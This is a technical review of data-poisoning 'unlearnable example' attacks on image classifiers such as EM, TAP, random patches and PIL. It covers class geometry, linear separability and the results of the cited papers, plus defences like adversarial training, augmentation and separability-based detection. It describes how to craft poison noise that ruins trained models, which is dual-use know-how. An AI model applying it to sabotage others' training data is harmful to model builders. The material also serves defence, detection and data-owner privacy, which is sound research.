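# Which feature-space properties make data-poisoning shortcuts effective against classifiers

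## Poisoned training sets, shortcuts and class geometry

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to make a model perform worse or behave as the attacker wants. In image classification, one family of attacks adds a faint pattern to every training picture. The pattern is correlated with the picture's label, so a network can learn the pattern instead of the picture's content. It then fails on ordinary pictures, which lack the pattern. Some patterns do far more damage than others of the same size. Researchers often try to explain the difference geometrically, by how tightly the added feature clusters within each class and how far apart the classes lie.

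### The setting

A classifier f has two parts. The encoder g turns a picture x into a feature vector, which is a list of numbers. The linear head h computes one weighted sum of those numbers per class and picks the class with the highest sum. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation f(x) = h(g(x)). Training adjusts the weights of both parts to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability.

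A clean training set consists of pairs (x, y), a picture and its label. The poisoner replaces each pair with (x + δ, y), keeping the correct label. The perturbation δ must stay within a budget, most often 8/255, so no pixel value can change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The picture looks the same to a person.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, describe the game between the two parties. The poisoner can change the victim's data but does not know the victim's architecture, starting weights or training routine. The victim then trains a new model from scratch. Ideally the poisoner would solve this problem:

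maximise over δ the loss L(f(x; θ(δ)), y) on clean data,
where θ(δ) minimises the sum of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the training set.

The attacker chooses perturbations δ so that a network that fits the poisoned images as well as it can performs as badly as possible on clean ones. Nobody can solve this problem directly for a deep network, because each improvement to δ would require running the whole training and differentiating through it. Every practical attack solves an easier problem instead, and the choice of that problem shapes the resulting perturbations.

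### Why a network may learn δ and ignore x

A classifier can lower its training loss by using any feature that predicts the label, whether a wing or a faint checkerboard. Wings are hard to learn because aeroplanes appear in many shapes and at many angles, while a checkerboard added to every aeroplane picture and no others is easy. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism as one of speed, with the perturbation letting the loss fall faster along the shortcut than along the meaningful content. Once the loss is close to zero, its gradients are also small, so further training does little to teach the classifier about wings.

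*When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for that last step by measuring how far a network's weights move during training. In networks that started from random weights, effective perturbations coincided with very small weight updates, much smaller than on clean data.

The size of the perturbation cannot explain the failure. Fowl and colleagues added random noise with the same 8/255 limit to CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on the noisy pictures. The network classified 90.52% of clean test pictures correctly, against 94.56% after clean training. Zhu and colleagues found an even smaller loss, from 94.45% to 94.11%. Random noise carries no information about the label, so it offers no shortcut. The failure is also not ordinary overfitting, in which a network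 does well on its training pictures and badly on new ones, because the poisoned models of Fowl and colleagues failed even on the clean originals of their training pictures.

### What counts as success

Poisoners want different things, and the word "effective" changes its meaning with the goal.

An availability attack aims to lower accuracy on all clean data. When it does so with small perturbations and correct labels across the training set, the poisoned images are called unlearnable examples. These attacks are measured by clean test accuracy, and lower is better for the poisoner. With ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10%, so an attack that lowers accuracy to about 10% has removed nearly everything useful. Accuracy can also fall below chance, as when one of Fowl and colleagues' attacks left ResNet-18 at 6.25%. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, state a stricter criterion,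 under which the trained model's performance must stay below a small threshold τ with probability at least 1 − α, whatever algorithm the victim uses. They concede that in practice τ can be tested only on a finite number of models and algorithms, so a published accuracy applies only to the ones tested.

According to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, older availability attacks typically injected a limited number of heavily altered points into an otherwise clean training set, and those points were relatively easy to spot.

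People can also poison data defensively, using unlearnable examples to try to make the photographs they post online useless to companies that scrape them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, call the owner the protector and the scraper the adversary, which reverses the usual roles. Unlike many ordinary attackers, the owner can't change the perturbation after releasing a picture, while the scraper can process the picture however it likes. Fowl and colleagues tested this kind of protection on face recognition, where their perturbations cut accuracy on the protected people from 86% to 8%.

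A second goal is to make the model misclassify chosen inputs, such as one particular test picture, while it works normally on everything else. The attack success rate is the share of chosen inputs that the model assigns to the class the poisoner wanted. Clean test accuracy should stay high, since a visible drop would alert the victim.

In a backdoor attack, the poisoner plants a trigger, such as a small patch, in some of the training images. The model later misbehaves only on inputs that carry the trigger. An effective backdoor combines a high attack success rate on triggered inputs with normal accuracy on clean ones. Unlearnable examples are designed to make clean accuracy collapse, which would be a defect in a backdoor. The geometry therefore differs too, because an unlearnable shortcut has to displace the real features, while a trigger has to coexist with them without disturbing them much.

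### EM, TAP and the models involved

Most of these attacks need a network to compute δ. The poisoner trains or borrows a surrogate model and crafts the perturbations on it, and these often work on the victim model too. Zhu and colleagues used ResNet-18 to craft error-minimising noise (EM), the attack that most later work uses as its reference point. The noise left a ResNet-18 victim at 24.17% clean accuracy, the deeper ResNet-50 at 23.57%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, at 27.35%.

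EM comes from Huang, Ma and colleagues, who introduced it in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). The substitute problem is

minimise over θ and over δ the sum of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ), with every δᵢ inside the budget.

The poisoner alternates between two steps. First, the poisoner trains the surrogate's weights θ for some steps to lower the loss on the currently poisoned pictures. Then the poisoner takes some gradient steps on each δᵢ, also to lower the loss on its picture, and clips δᵢ back into the budget. After many rounds, the noise makes the training loss tiny, and there seems to be little left to learn. The poisoner's goal is to raise the loss on clean data, but neither step uses that loss, so the damage there is a by-product. The poisoner can compute one δ per picture or one per class.

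Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), from Fowl and colleagues, trains a surrogate once on clean data and then keeps it fixed. The poisoner perturbs each image until the surrogate classifies it as a chosen wrong class. The image keeps its correct label in the training set.

The victim's training procedure matters as much as its architecture. Standard training fits the pictures as they are. At every step, adversarial training searches for the small change to each picture that raises the loss most, then trains on the changed version. Fowl and colleagues distinguish this from training on a poisoned set, where the perturbations are fixed and the victim only has to fit those exact pictures. Adversarial training keeps recomputing its perturbations until the network classifies correctly throughout a neighbourhood of each picture.

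Adversarial training defeats EM poisoning. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, clean accuracy after EM poisoning rose from 24.17% under standard training to 52.81% under adversarial training that allowed changes of 2/255, and to 84.29% at 4/255. At 8/255 it was 84.57%, close to the 85.10% that adversarial training reached on clean data. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), Fu and colleagues explain that EM makes the ordinary training loss small, but an adversarial change to an EM image can still raise the loss considerably, leaving the model much to learn. Their variant of EM minimises the adversarial loss instead. Adversarial training at 8/255 also lowers accuracy by about nine points even when the training data is not poisoned.

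### The same attack, different numbers

Papers report different results for EM on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 victim trained from scratch, which makes it hard to compare attacks between them.

| Paper | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after EM poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ren, Xu and colleagues | 93.79% | 14.74% |
| Wang and colleagues | 93.40% | 18.47% |
| Fowl and colleagues | 94.56% | 19.85% |
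| Zhu and colleagues | 94.45% | 24.17% |

The first row comes from *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which also reports 15.88% for EM on CIFAR-10 in another experiment. The values in the clean column barely differ, which suggests that the differences come from how each group crafted the noise or how its victim models responded to it. Results for TAP also vary. Fowl and colleagues report 7.25% for the class-targeted version, while Zhu and colleagues report 11.21% for an attack they attribute to the same group. The baseline is very different when the victim starts from pretrained weights, with Li and colleagues reporting 61.82% for EM on a pretrained ResNet-18.

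The first and last rows differ by almost ten points, which is more than many of the improvements reported for new attacks. An attack that left ResNet-18 at 16% would seem clearly better than EM when compared with Zhu and colleagues' figure, but worse when compared with Ren and colleagues' figure. Comparisons are safe only within a paper, and preferably within one experiment.

### Spread and distance

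Ren and colleagues give the definitions in their simplest form. The class mean cₖ is the average of all perturbations in class k. The intra-class spread σₖ is the average Euclidean distance from those perturbations to cₖ. The inter-class distance between classes i and j is the Euclidean distance between cᵢ and cⱼ. When the spread is small and the distance is large, the perturbations form compact, well-separated clusters.

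As a toy example, suppose that a picture has only two neighbouring pixels, and that classes A and B each contain one dark picture, (40, 40), and one bright picture, (200, 200). The clean classes are identical, so any difference between the poisoned classes must come from δ. In class A, the poisoner adds (8, −8) to the dark picture and (6, −6) to the bright one. In class B, the poisoner reverses the signs, adding (−8, 8) to the dark picture and (−6, 6) to the bright one.

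The mean perturbation for class A is (7, −7). Both of its perturbations lie √2 from that mean, so the spread is about 1.4. Class B has its mean at (−7, 7) and the same spread. The distance between the means is √(14² + 14²), or about 19.8, so the two clusters are tight and far apart.

But the victim model trains on x + δ, not δ alone, so class A now consists of (48, 32) and (206, 194). The distance between the class means is still 19.8, because the clean means coincide. The spread has risen to 113.1, nearly all of it due to the difference between dark and bright pictures. By these figures, the classes look heavily mixed.

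An encoder that subtracts the second pixel from the first, as a crude edge detector would, turns class A into 16 and 12 and class B into −16 and −12, so the clusters are tight again. An encoder that averages the two pixels gives 40 and 200 for each class, so the shortcut disappears.

| Where one measures | Spread within each class | Distance between class means |
|---|---|---|
| δ alone | 1.4 | 19.8 |
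| x + δ | 113.1 | 19.8 |
| g(x + δ), g subtracts | 2 | 28 |
| g(x + δ), g averages | 80 | 0 |

The second row of numbers is misleading because a straight line still separates the two classes of x + δ perfectly. The first pixel is always brighter in class A, and the second is always brighter in class B. The large spread runs along the direction of overall brightness, while the gap between the classes runs across it, and an average distance to the mean combines all directions. So a large spread does not prove that a linear classifier would fail. Spread and distance also depend on the scale of the features. If an encoder multiplied all its outputs by ten, both would grow tenfold, but the head's task would be no harder or easier. Spread relative to distance is therefore more informative than either number alone.

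Papers on poisoning measure class geometry in different spaces. Ren and colleagues use δ alone, which has the advantage of not requiring a network. Yu and colleagues theoretically analyze latent features, the output of an encoder, and argue that there too a larger distance and a smaller spread make a stronger attack. Zhu and colleagues look at the covariance of g(x + δ) within each class. They also explain why features can behave so differently from pixels. In a purely linear classifier, g is the identity, so f is just h and the budget on δ strictly limits how far the features can move. A deep encoder can amplify a small input change at each layer, so a bound of 8/255 on the pixels puts no comparable bound on the features.

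An experiment by Ren and colleagues shows the gap between these measurements on real data. They took EM perturbations for CIFAR-10 and shuffled them among the pictures of the same class, so that each picture carried noise computed for a different one. Each class kept the same set of perturbations, so the class means, spreads and distances of δ could not change, and neither could the class means of x + δ. Clean test accuracy nevertheless rose from 15.88% to 30.74%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose from 6.59% to 21.63%. Part of what makes EM work must therefore be the fit between each δ and its own picture, which no statistic computed on δ alone can measure.

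## Noise that a linear classifier can separate

In Ren and colleagues' experiment, shuffling EM perturbations among images of the same class weakened them, but the victim model still reached only 30.74% accuracy. Most of the damage remains when the perturbations no longer match their images, so the perturbations alone may reveal the label. One can test this by training classifiers on the perturbations alone and finding how simple a classifier can still predict their classes.

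### Reading the label from the noise

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran this test on CIFAR-10 in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. They flattened each perturbation into a vector, scaled it to unit length and gave it the label of its image. Then they trained two small classifiers on the perturbations alone: a linear model and a network with one hidden layer of 30 units.

The perturbations came from attacks that work in different ways. DeepConfuse trains a second network to generate the noise. Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks (NTGA) use a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks train. The others were EM, TAP and the untargeted version of TAP, which raises the surrogate's loss without aiming at a particular wrong class.

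| Training data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NTGA noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| EM noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| TAP noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Untargeted adversarial noise | 91.5% | 99.9% |

The perturbations are much simpler than the pictures. Although these accuracies are on the training data, which a flexible enough classifier can memorise, the linear model had only about 3,000 weights per class to fit 50,000 points, and it classified just half of the clean pictures correctly.

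The noise might have been linearly separable because the surrogates all used ReLU, a component that makes a network's output piecewise linear in its input. To test this, Yu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smooth tanh function and crafted EM, TAP and the untargeted noise again. The linear model still fitted 100% of the EM noise, 100% of the TAP noise and 92.7% of the untargeted noise.

This evidence does not prove that a deep network trained on poisoned data uses the noise. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, tested that more directly. They trained ResNet-18 on EM-poisoned images, then added perturbations made for one class to images of another. The network predicted the perturbation's class 99.91% of the time and never predicted the image's class.

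### Building the noise without a network

If linear separability does the damage, then noise with no other merit should work too. Yu and colleagues built such noise from random numbers, without a surrogate and without looking at the pictures. For a 32 × 32 picture and patches of 8 × 8 pixels, their procedure goes like this:

1. Draw 25 random numbers for each picture from a normal distribution.
2. For each class, multiply these lists by a random matrix, so that the numbers vary together in a way peculiar to that class.
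3. Give each class its own corner of a 25-dimensional cube and shift the class's points there. If the cube is large enough, a flat boundary separates any two classes.
4. Turn each number into a uniform 8 × 8 patch, lay the patches side by side in a 5 × 5 grid and crop the result to the size of the picture.
5. Scale the pattern down and add it to the picture.

The scaling fixes the pattern's Euclidean length at √d · 6/255, where d is the number of values in the picture. A typical value therefore changes by 6/255, though some values may change by more.

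Training on the synthetic noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.69% to 13.54%. In the same comparison, EM reduced it to 19.93%, DeepConfuse to 28.77%, NTGA to 33.29%, and the adversarial examples of Fowl and colleagues to 6.25%. The adversarial examples are the better poison if the aim is the lowest accuracy. Yu and colleagues instead measure success by closeness to random guessing, which is 10% accuracy. By that measure the synthetic noise is slightly better, at 3.54 points away compared with 3.75 for the adversarial examples.

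On datasets with more classes, the noise was a bit less effective than the drops in accuracy suggest. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100, and from 79.7% to 11.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Random guessing would give 1% on either, so the models had still learned something about the images.

The saving in time is enormous. On the ImageNet subset, EM took more than 28,000 seconds and adversarial examples more than 30,000, which is about eight hours each on a single graphics processor. The synthetic noise took under three seconds and needed no graphics processor. (The abstract speaks of "dozens of hours" for earlier attacks on ImageNet, well above the measured eight.)

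Linear separability is not always sufficient for an availability attack, although Yu and colleagues conclude from these results that it is. In their own ablation, they skipped the patches and drew a separate number for every pixel value. Victim models trained with standard random crops and flips then kept high accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Yu and colleagues suggest that patches help because they make neighbouring pixels resemble each other, as in natural pictures. This might matter because moving a coarse pattern by two pixels leaves most of it in place, while moving pixel-sized noise by the same distance produces a different pattern.

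The effect of separable noise also depends on the victim's architecture. Zhu and colleagues tested Random(C), which adds one fixed pattern to every picture of a class, with each value set to +8/255 or −8/255 by a coin flip. A linear model fits 100% of the resulting pictures. The noise cut accuracy to 11.02% for ResNet-18 and 9.95% for the wider WRN34-10, but DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, kept 80.63% and a vision transformer kept 55.71%. On CIFAR-100, even ResNet-18 kept 53.59%. So separable noise can be enough to ruin a classifier, but it has to survive the victim's preprocessing, and the victim's architecture has to be susceptible to it.

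### When the whole poisoned dataset becomes separable

A linear classifier that can separate the noise δ by class might fail on x + δ, the poisoned images the victim trains on. Zhu and colleagues prove that for Random(C) noise, a linear classifier can still separate the poisoned images if they have enough pixels.

Suppose that each of N pictures has d values between 0 and 1, and that there are C classes. Class k has a pattern vₖ whose entries are +ε or −ε with equal probability. Now take the patterns themselves as the weights of a linear classifier, so that the score for class k is the inner product of vₖ with the poisoned picture x + v_y. (An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) The scores are

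correct class: v_y · x + dε²
any other class k: vₖ · x + vₖ · v_y.

The term dε² is the pattern's dot product with itself, to which each of the d entries contributes ε². The other terms are sums of random signs, which mostly cancel. The proof requires every |vₖ · x| to stay below dε²/3 and every vₖ · v_y between different classes to stay below dε²/4. Then the correct class scores more than 8dε²/12 and every other class scores less than 7dε²/12, so the classifier labels the picture correctly.

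A standard inequality bounds the chance that a random sum strays too far. Adding up the chances over all pictures and classes gives the theorem: the poisoned dataset is linearly separable with probability at least

1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32)).

The noise is easier to separate when images have more pixel values, d, because the noise pattern's dot product with itself grows in proportion to d, while its chance dot product with an image grows only with √d. A larger perturbation budget, ε, also helps. Separability depends on dε², so quadrupling d has the same effect as doubling ε.

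The formula guarantees nothing for CIFAR-10, though, because with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, dε² is only about 3 and the bound is far below zero. At the same ε, with 50,000 pictures in ten classes, the bound rises above zero only once each picture has about 253,000 values, roughly a colour photograph 290 pixels square. For CIFAR-sized pictures, ε would have to be about 73/255, and anyone could see the noise. The classifier did much better on real data than the bound guarantees. When Zhu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it classified 49,963 of the 50,000 pictures correctly.

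The second theorem covers patterns that are constant within each of k regions of the image. Its bound has k in place of d, so it depends on the number of independent values, regardless of how many pixels each one covers. The bound is again much too conservative. The Region-16 pattern has only 16 independent values, yet a linear model fits 99.87% of the images that carry it.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how separability grows with the budget. The table gives the training accuracy of a linear model on poisoned CIFAR-10. RobustEM is Fu and colleagues' variant of EM, which minimises the adversarial loss.

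| Budget | Region-16 | EM | RobustEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 46.53% | 46.53% | 46.53% |
| 1/255 | 67.85% | 76.63% | 55.44% |
| 2/255 | 89.06% | 93.15% | 61.29% |
| 4/255 | 98.32% | 99.87% | 69.03% |
| 8/255 | 99.87% | 99.99% | 78.49% |

Another theorem gives a lower bound on the perturbation budget. It uses the hinge loss, which penalises a classifier whenever the correct class's score does not exceed every other class's score by at least 1. Suppose a linear classifier has an average hinge loss of at least μ₁ on the clean data, and its loss on the poisoned data plus a penalty for large weights is at most μ₂, where μ₂ is smaller than μ₁. Then at least one perturbation must change some pixel value by at least μ₁ / (2μ₂(C − 1)), because a small perturbation can shift a weighted sum appreciably only if the weights are large, and the penalty limits the weights.

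The same reasoning could explain when shortcuts survive adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a class-wise pattern already makes the data separable at budget ε, enlarging every entry by η without changing its sign keeps the data separable even if someone then changes every value by up to η. An adversarially trained victim would therefore still find the shortcut if the poison's budget exceeded the defender's by enough. Their experiments with 8/255 EM noise fit this reasonably well. Clean accuracy was 10.13% when the defence allowed changes of 2/255, 18.64% at 3/255 and 69.92% at 4/255. However, they trained without crops or flips, and *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports 52.81% for EM at 2/255, which suggests that the threshold depends a lot on the set-up.

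Separability also makes a poison easy to detect. Zhu and colleagues propose fitting a linear model or a two-layer network to the whole dataset and classifying the dataset as poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%. On clean CIFAR-10, training accuracy is 46.53% for the linear model and 57.33% for the two-layer network.

They then tried to break the separability with stronger random crops, colour changes and conversion of some pictures to grey. After this, a two-layer network could fit only 27.28% of the EM pictures, about the same as the 27.41% it fit on clean ones. ResNet-18's clean test accuracy rose from 10.09% to 75.62%. This is better evidence that separability plays a causal role than a correlation across attacks would be, although heavy augmentation also changes other things about training.

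RobustEM suggests that poisoning noise can work without being fully linearly separable. A linear model fits only 78.49% of its pictures at the usual budget, yet ResNet-18 reaches only 25.30% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore call separability sufficient but not necessary. RobustEM is a somewhat weak counterexample, because 78.49% is still far above the 46.53% for clean data, so a good deal of linear signal remains. Autoregressive noise is a stronger one, since a linear model does no better on it than on clean pictures and ResNet-18 still falls to 17.18%.

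### How alike the perturbations of one class are

A class-wise attack adds the same pattern to every picture of a class, so its noise has no intra-class spread. EM usually computes a separate perturbation for each picture. Zhu and colleagues guessed that these perturbations are still similar within a class, and measured this similarity in two ways.

Cosine similarity is 1 for two perturbations that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions and is 0 when they are identical. To compute it, Zhu and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the perturbations of each class and averaged the divergence in both directions. The last column gives ResNet-18's final clean accuracy in their experiments.

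| Noise | Cosine within a class | Cosine across classes | KL across classes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTGA | 0.7757 | 0.2317 | 1.7677 | 11.23% |
| EM | 0.1232 | 0.0024 | 0.9961 | 10.09% |
| Error-maximising | 0.0253 | 0.0036 | 0.0314 | 7.19% |
| Autoregressive | 0.0012 | −0.0001 | 0.0353 | 17.18% |

For plain random noise, the cosines were 0.0000 within classes and −0.0003 across classes, and the KL divergence across classes was 0.0002. The KL divergence within a class was at most 0.0004 for every attack, but this is not very informative because Zhu and colleagues measured it between two random halves of the same class, and two random halves of any large set will be similar. The useful comparison is with random noise, from which all four attacks differ clearly.

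Two EM perturbations from the same class have an average cosine similarity of 0.12, or an angle of about 83 degrees. A linear model sorts the perturbations by class perfectly even though those within a class are nearly perpendicular to each other.

If every perturbation has length one, the average cosine within a class is roughly the squared length of the class mean. The EM class means therefore have a length of about 0.35. A perturbation is typically about 0.94 from its class mean, while two class means are only about 0.49 apart, so the scatter within a class is almost twice the gap between classes. A linear classifier can still separate the classes because most of the scatter runs in the thousands of directions that don't blur the boundary, as brightness did in the two-pixel example.

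The same calculation for NTGA gives a spread of about 0.47 and a distance of about 1.04, so its clusters are compact and far apart. A ratio of spread to distance, such as the Classwise Separability Discriminant, would rate EM noise about four times worse than NTGA. Yet EM damages the victim classifiers slightly more here, and considerably more in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. Error-maximising noise has less than a quarter of EM's cosine similarity within a class, but leaves the lowest accuracy of all. Similarity within a class therefore doesn't rank these attacks by strength, though four attacks are thin evidence.

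### Perturbation-Induced Linearization

Most attackers produce linearly separable noise by accident. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, January 2026) introduces a method, PIL, designed to produce it using a purely linear surrogate.

The first step is to train a linear classifier f on the clean pictures. It has one weight for each pixel value and class, and no constant term. The second step is to start each δ at random values within the 8/255 budget and take 30 small steps that lower

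λ · CE(f(δ), y) + (1 − λ) · KL(f(x − δ), uniform), with λ = 0.9,

clipping δ back into the budget each time. CE is the cross-entropy loss. The first term is small when the linear classifier can read the correct class from δ alone. The second is small when the classifier, given x − δ, finds all classes equally likely, so that a linear model can get nothing useful from the picture's content. The last step is to release x − δ with its correct label y.

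For a linear classifier without a constant term, f(x − δ) equals f(x) − f(δ). If the classifier labels δ "aeroplane", subtracting δ from an aeroplane picture removes linear evidence for that label. The victim model, trained from scratch, can still learn to associate −δ with "aeroplane", but this rule contradicts the evidence in clean pictures.

Liu and colleagues varied λ to measure how much each term contributes. The first term, the label signal in the noise, causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. With ordinary crops and flips, ResNet-18 fell to 13.12% when they used only this term, slightly lower than the 15.98% for the mixture. It reached 90.71% when they used only the second term, which hides the linearly readable content. The second term helped the attack mainly under other augmentations. When the victim blanked out random squares of each picture, accuracy was 12.34% with the mixture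 and 21.58% with the first term alone.

Elsewhere in the paper, the full method lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10, from 72.70% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.00% to 2.26% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On the two 100-class datasets, these accuracies are much closer to chance than those Yu and colleagues achieved with random patches. Of the tested combinations, the method was least effective with MobileNet-V2, a small network for phones, on SVHN, where accuracy remained at 28.48%.

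Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 took about 41 seconds with PIL, 1,650 with EM, 40,000 with TAP and 54,000 with RobustEM. Random patches took only 2.5 seconds but were easier to defeat. When the victim converted its images to greyscale, its accuracy was 82.79% with the patches and only 17.01% with PIL. Both kinds of noise are linearly separable, so the difference must have another cause, presumably how much of the signal is in colour.

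Adversarial training undoes PIL much as it undoes other attacks. The victim's accuracy recovered to 78.15% when the defence allowed changes of 2/255 and to 83.36% at 4/255. EM was even less effective in these experiments, with the victim reaching 87.04% at 2/255. Zhu and colleagues found 10.13% at the same setting, and this discrepancy makes their match between theorem and experiment look less secure.

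Liu and colleagues also think that unlearnable examples in general work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones, which can't represent complicated content. To measure linearity, they use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack on trained models. FGSM computes how the loss at a given picture changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. If the network were exactly linear, this single step would find the worst possible change of that size. In a strongly curved network, the slope at one point predicts the loss a step away less well. They therefore take a large drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign of a more linear network.

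A network trained only on poisoned pictures has hardly any accuracy to lose, so the experiment compared networks trained on a mix of clean and poisoned pictures with a network trained on the clean share alone. With half of the data poisoned by PIL, an FGSM step of 1/255 cut accuracy from 89.73% to 45.33%. The same step cut the accuracy of the network trained on the clean half from 87.69% to 59.69%, so the poison added 16.40 percentage points to the drop. At this mixture, the eight poisoning attacks tested each added between 9.60 and 25.44 points.

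A network that relies on a faint pattern will be sensitive to faint changes whether or not its response is linear, so fragility does not establish linearity. They also measured how strongly the network's outputs react to small changes in the input, and found that PIL raised the weakest reaction from 0.334 to 0.799 and the strongest from 69.03 to 72.76. This is evidence of greater sensitivity, but it does not directly measure curvature. The autoregressive noise, which no linear classifier can separate, added 25.15 points to the FGSM drop, more than PIL did. When only a tenth of the data carried noise from Self-Ensemble Protection (SEP), an attack crafted on several saved stages of a surrogate's training, the network became less vulnerable to FGSM than its clean counterpart. PIL's success is good evidence that linear surrogates are enough to craft strong noise, but linearisation of the victim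 remains a hypothesis supported by a rather indirect measure.

### Poisoning only part of the data

Nearly every victim model so far was trained only on poisoned images. But a scraper will usually find clean images too, and a small share of them is enough to restore the model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with different shares of the training data poisoned. The last column shows the accuracy their networks reached when trained only on the clean tenth of the data.

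| Attack | 50% poisoned | 80% poisoned | 90% poisoned | Clean 10% alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 89.45% | 82.15% | 70.37% | 69.36% |
| NTGA | 89.61% | 81.13% | 71.49% | 70.04% |
| Random patches | 88.74% | 81.62% | 74.30% | 71.12% |
| PIL | 89.34% | 82.26% | 76.97% | 68.78% |
| TAP | 89.79% | 83.92% | 80.40% | 71.08% |
| SEP | 90.01% | 85.70% | 82.47% | 77.96% |

With 90% of the training data poisoned by EM, the victim model reached 70.37% accuracy. Training on the clean 10% alone gave 69.36%, so the 45,000 poisoned images added only about one percentage point. EM therefore protected those images quite well, even though the scraper ended up with a usable model.

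On this measure, PIL looks weaker than it did under full poisoning. Adding its images to the clean tenth of the training data raised accuracy by about eight points, and adding TAP's raised it by about nine. Liu and colleagues define unlearnability as the absence of any contribution from the protected data, so this result counts against their own method. They note, however, that 45,000 PIL images help less than 5,000 additional clean ones would. Small differences in the table mean little, because the clean column ranges from 68.78% to 77.96% for what should be the same experiment.

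Yu and colleagues had found the same pattern, with higher accuracies. Training on the clean tenth alone gave 82.6%, and adding the EM-poisoned remainder gave 85.2%. The 70.37% figure therefore reflects how well the victim trains on 5,000 clean pictures at least as much as it reflects EM.

Why doesn't the shortcut drown out the clean pictures? Liu and colleagues answer with gradients. Let α be the poisoned share, L_c the average loss on the clean pictures and L_u the average loss on the poisoned ones. One small training step with learning rate η changes the clean loss by

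−η ∇L_c · [α∇L_u + (1 − α)∇L_c].

If the two gradients are perpendicular, their inner product is zero and only −η(1 − α)‖∇L_c‖² remains. The network then learns from the clean pictures as if the poisoned ones were absent, but more slowly. With 90% of the pictures poisoned, each step makes a tenth of the progress it would make on clean pictures alone.

The algebra is correct, but the assumption behind it holds only part of the time. Liu and colleagues state it for every stage of training. In their own measurements, the gradients from clean and TAP-poisoned pictures point in almost exactly the same direction after one epoch (one pass through the training data), with a cosine of 1.000. The cosine first drops close to zero in the fourth epoch, climbs back to 0.395 in the fifth and settles near zero only from the ninth. They also took these measurements on networks trained only on poisoned data,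 while the theorem is about mixtures.

Much of the effect has a simpler explanation. The shortcut brings the loss on poisoned images close to zero. Clean images don't contain the shortcut, so their loss stays high and their gradients stay large until the network learns to recognise the content.

If that is right, poisoning every picture in one class should work better than poisoning a random share of all classes, because the model then has no clean pictures of that class to learn from. When Yu and colleagues used their random patches to poison every picture in one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.7%. They also poisoned the pictures of 50 people in WebFace, a face-recognition dataset with 10,575 people. The model recognised those 50 people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80% of the time. So a person who poisons every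 picture of herself can get protection even if nobody else poisons theirs.

### How quickly networks pick up the noise

The shortcut explanation depends on the noise being quicker to learn than the content. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 at several learning rates. At an initial rate of 0.0001, too low for the network to fit clean CIFAR-10 properly, it still reached 100% training accuracy on the poisoned versions. At 0.01 and 0.001, training accuracy on poisoned data rose quickly to 100%, while accuracy on clean test images stayed low or rose slightly before falling.

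That brief rise can be large with the right learning rate and stopping point. The best clean accuracy at any point was 40.80% for EM and 79.30% for Random(C), compared with 10.09% and 11.02% at the end of ordinary training. The networks had learned real features and then lost them. A victim could benefit by stopping early, but would need clean images to know when, because accuracy on poisoned validation data looks excellent throughout.

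Sandoval-Segura and colleagues stated a general rule about learning speed in the title of their 2022 paper, *Poisons That Are Learned Faster Are More Effective*. Zhu and colleagues cite that paper as the origin of the Region patterns. Gradient measurements by Liu and colleagues allow a rough check of the rule across different attacks. If a network doesn't use the noise δ, a clean image and its poisoned copy will produce nearly the same gradient, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Once the network uses the noise, the gradients should diverge.

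| Attack | Cosine, epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | −0.117 | −0.000 | 0.234 | 0.125 | 24.82% |
| Random patches | 0.205 | −0.090 | 0.066 | −0.014 | 23.92% |
| PIL | 0.561 | 0.276 | 0.030 | 0.120 | 12.87% |
| TAP | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.936 | 0.055 | 19.11% |
| SEP | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.845 | 0.740 | 8.94% |

By this measure, the networks learned EM and the random patches within the first epoch but took three or four epochs to respond to TAP and SEP. TAP and SEP still did more damage in the end, and across these five attacks the shortcuts learned fastest were the least harmful. The cosine is only an indirect sign of learning, however, and speed may well predict damage among variants of a single attack.

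## How spread and distance move the decision boundary in a two-class model

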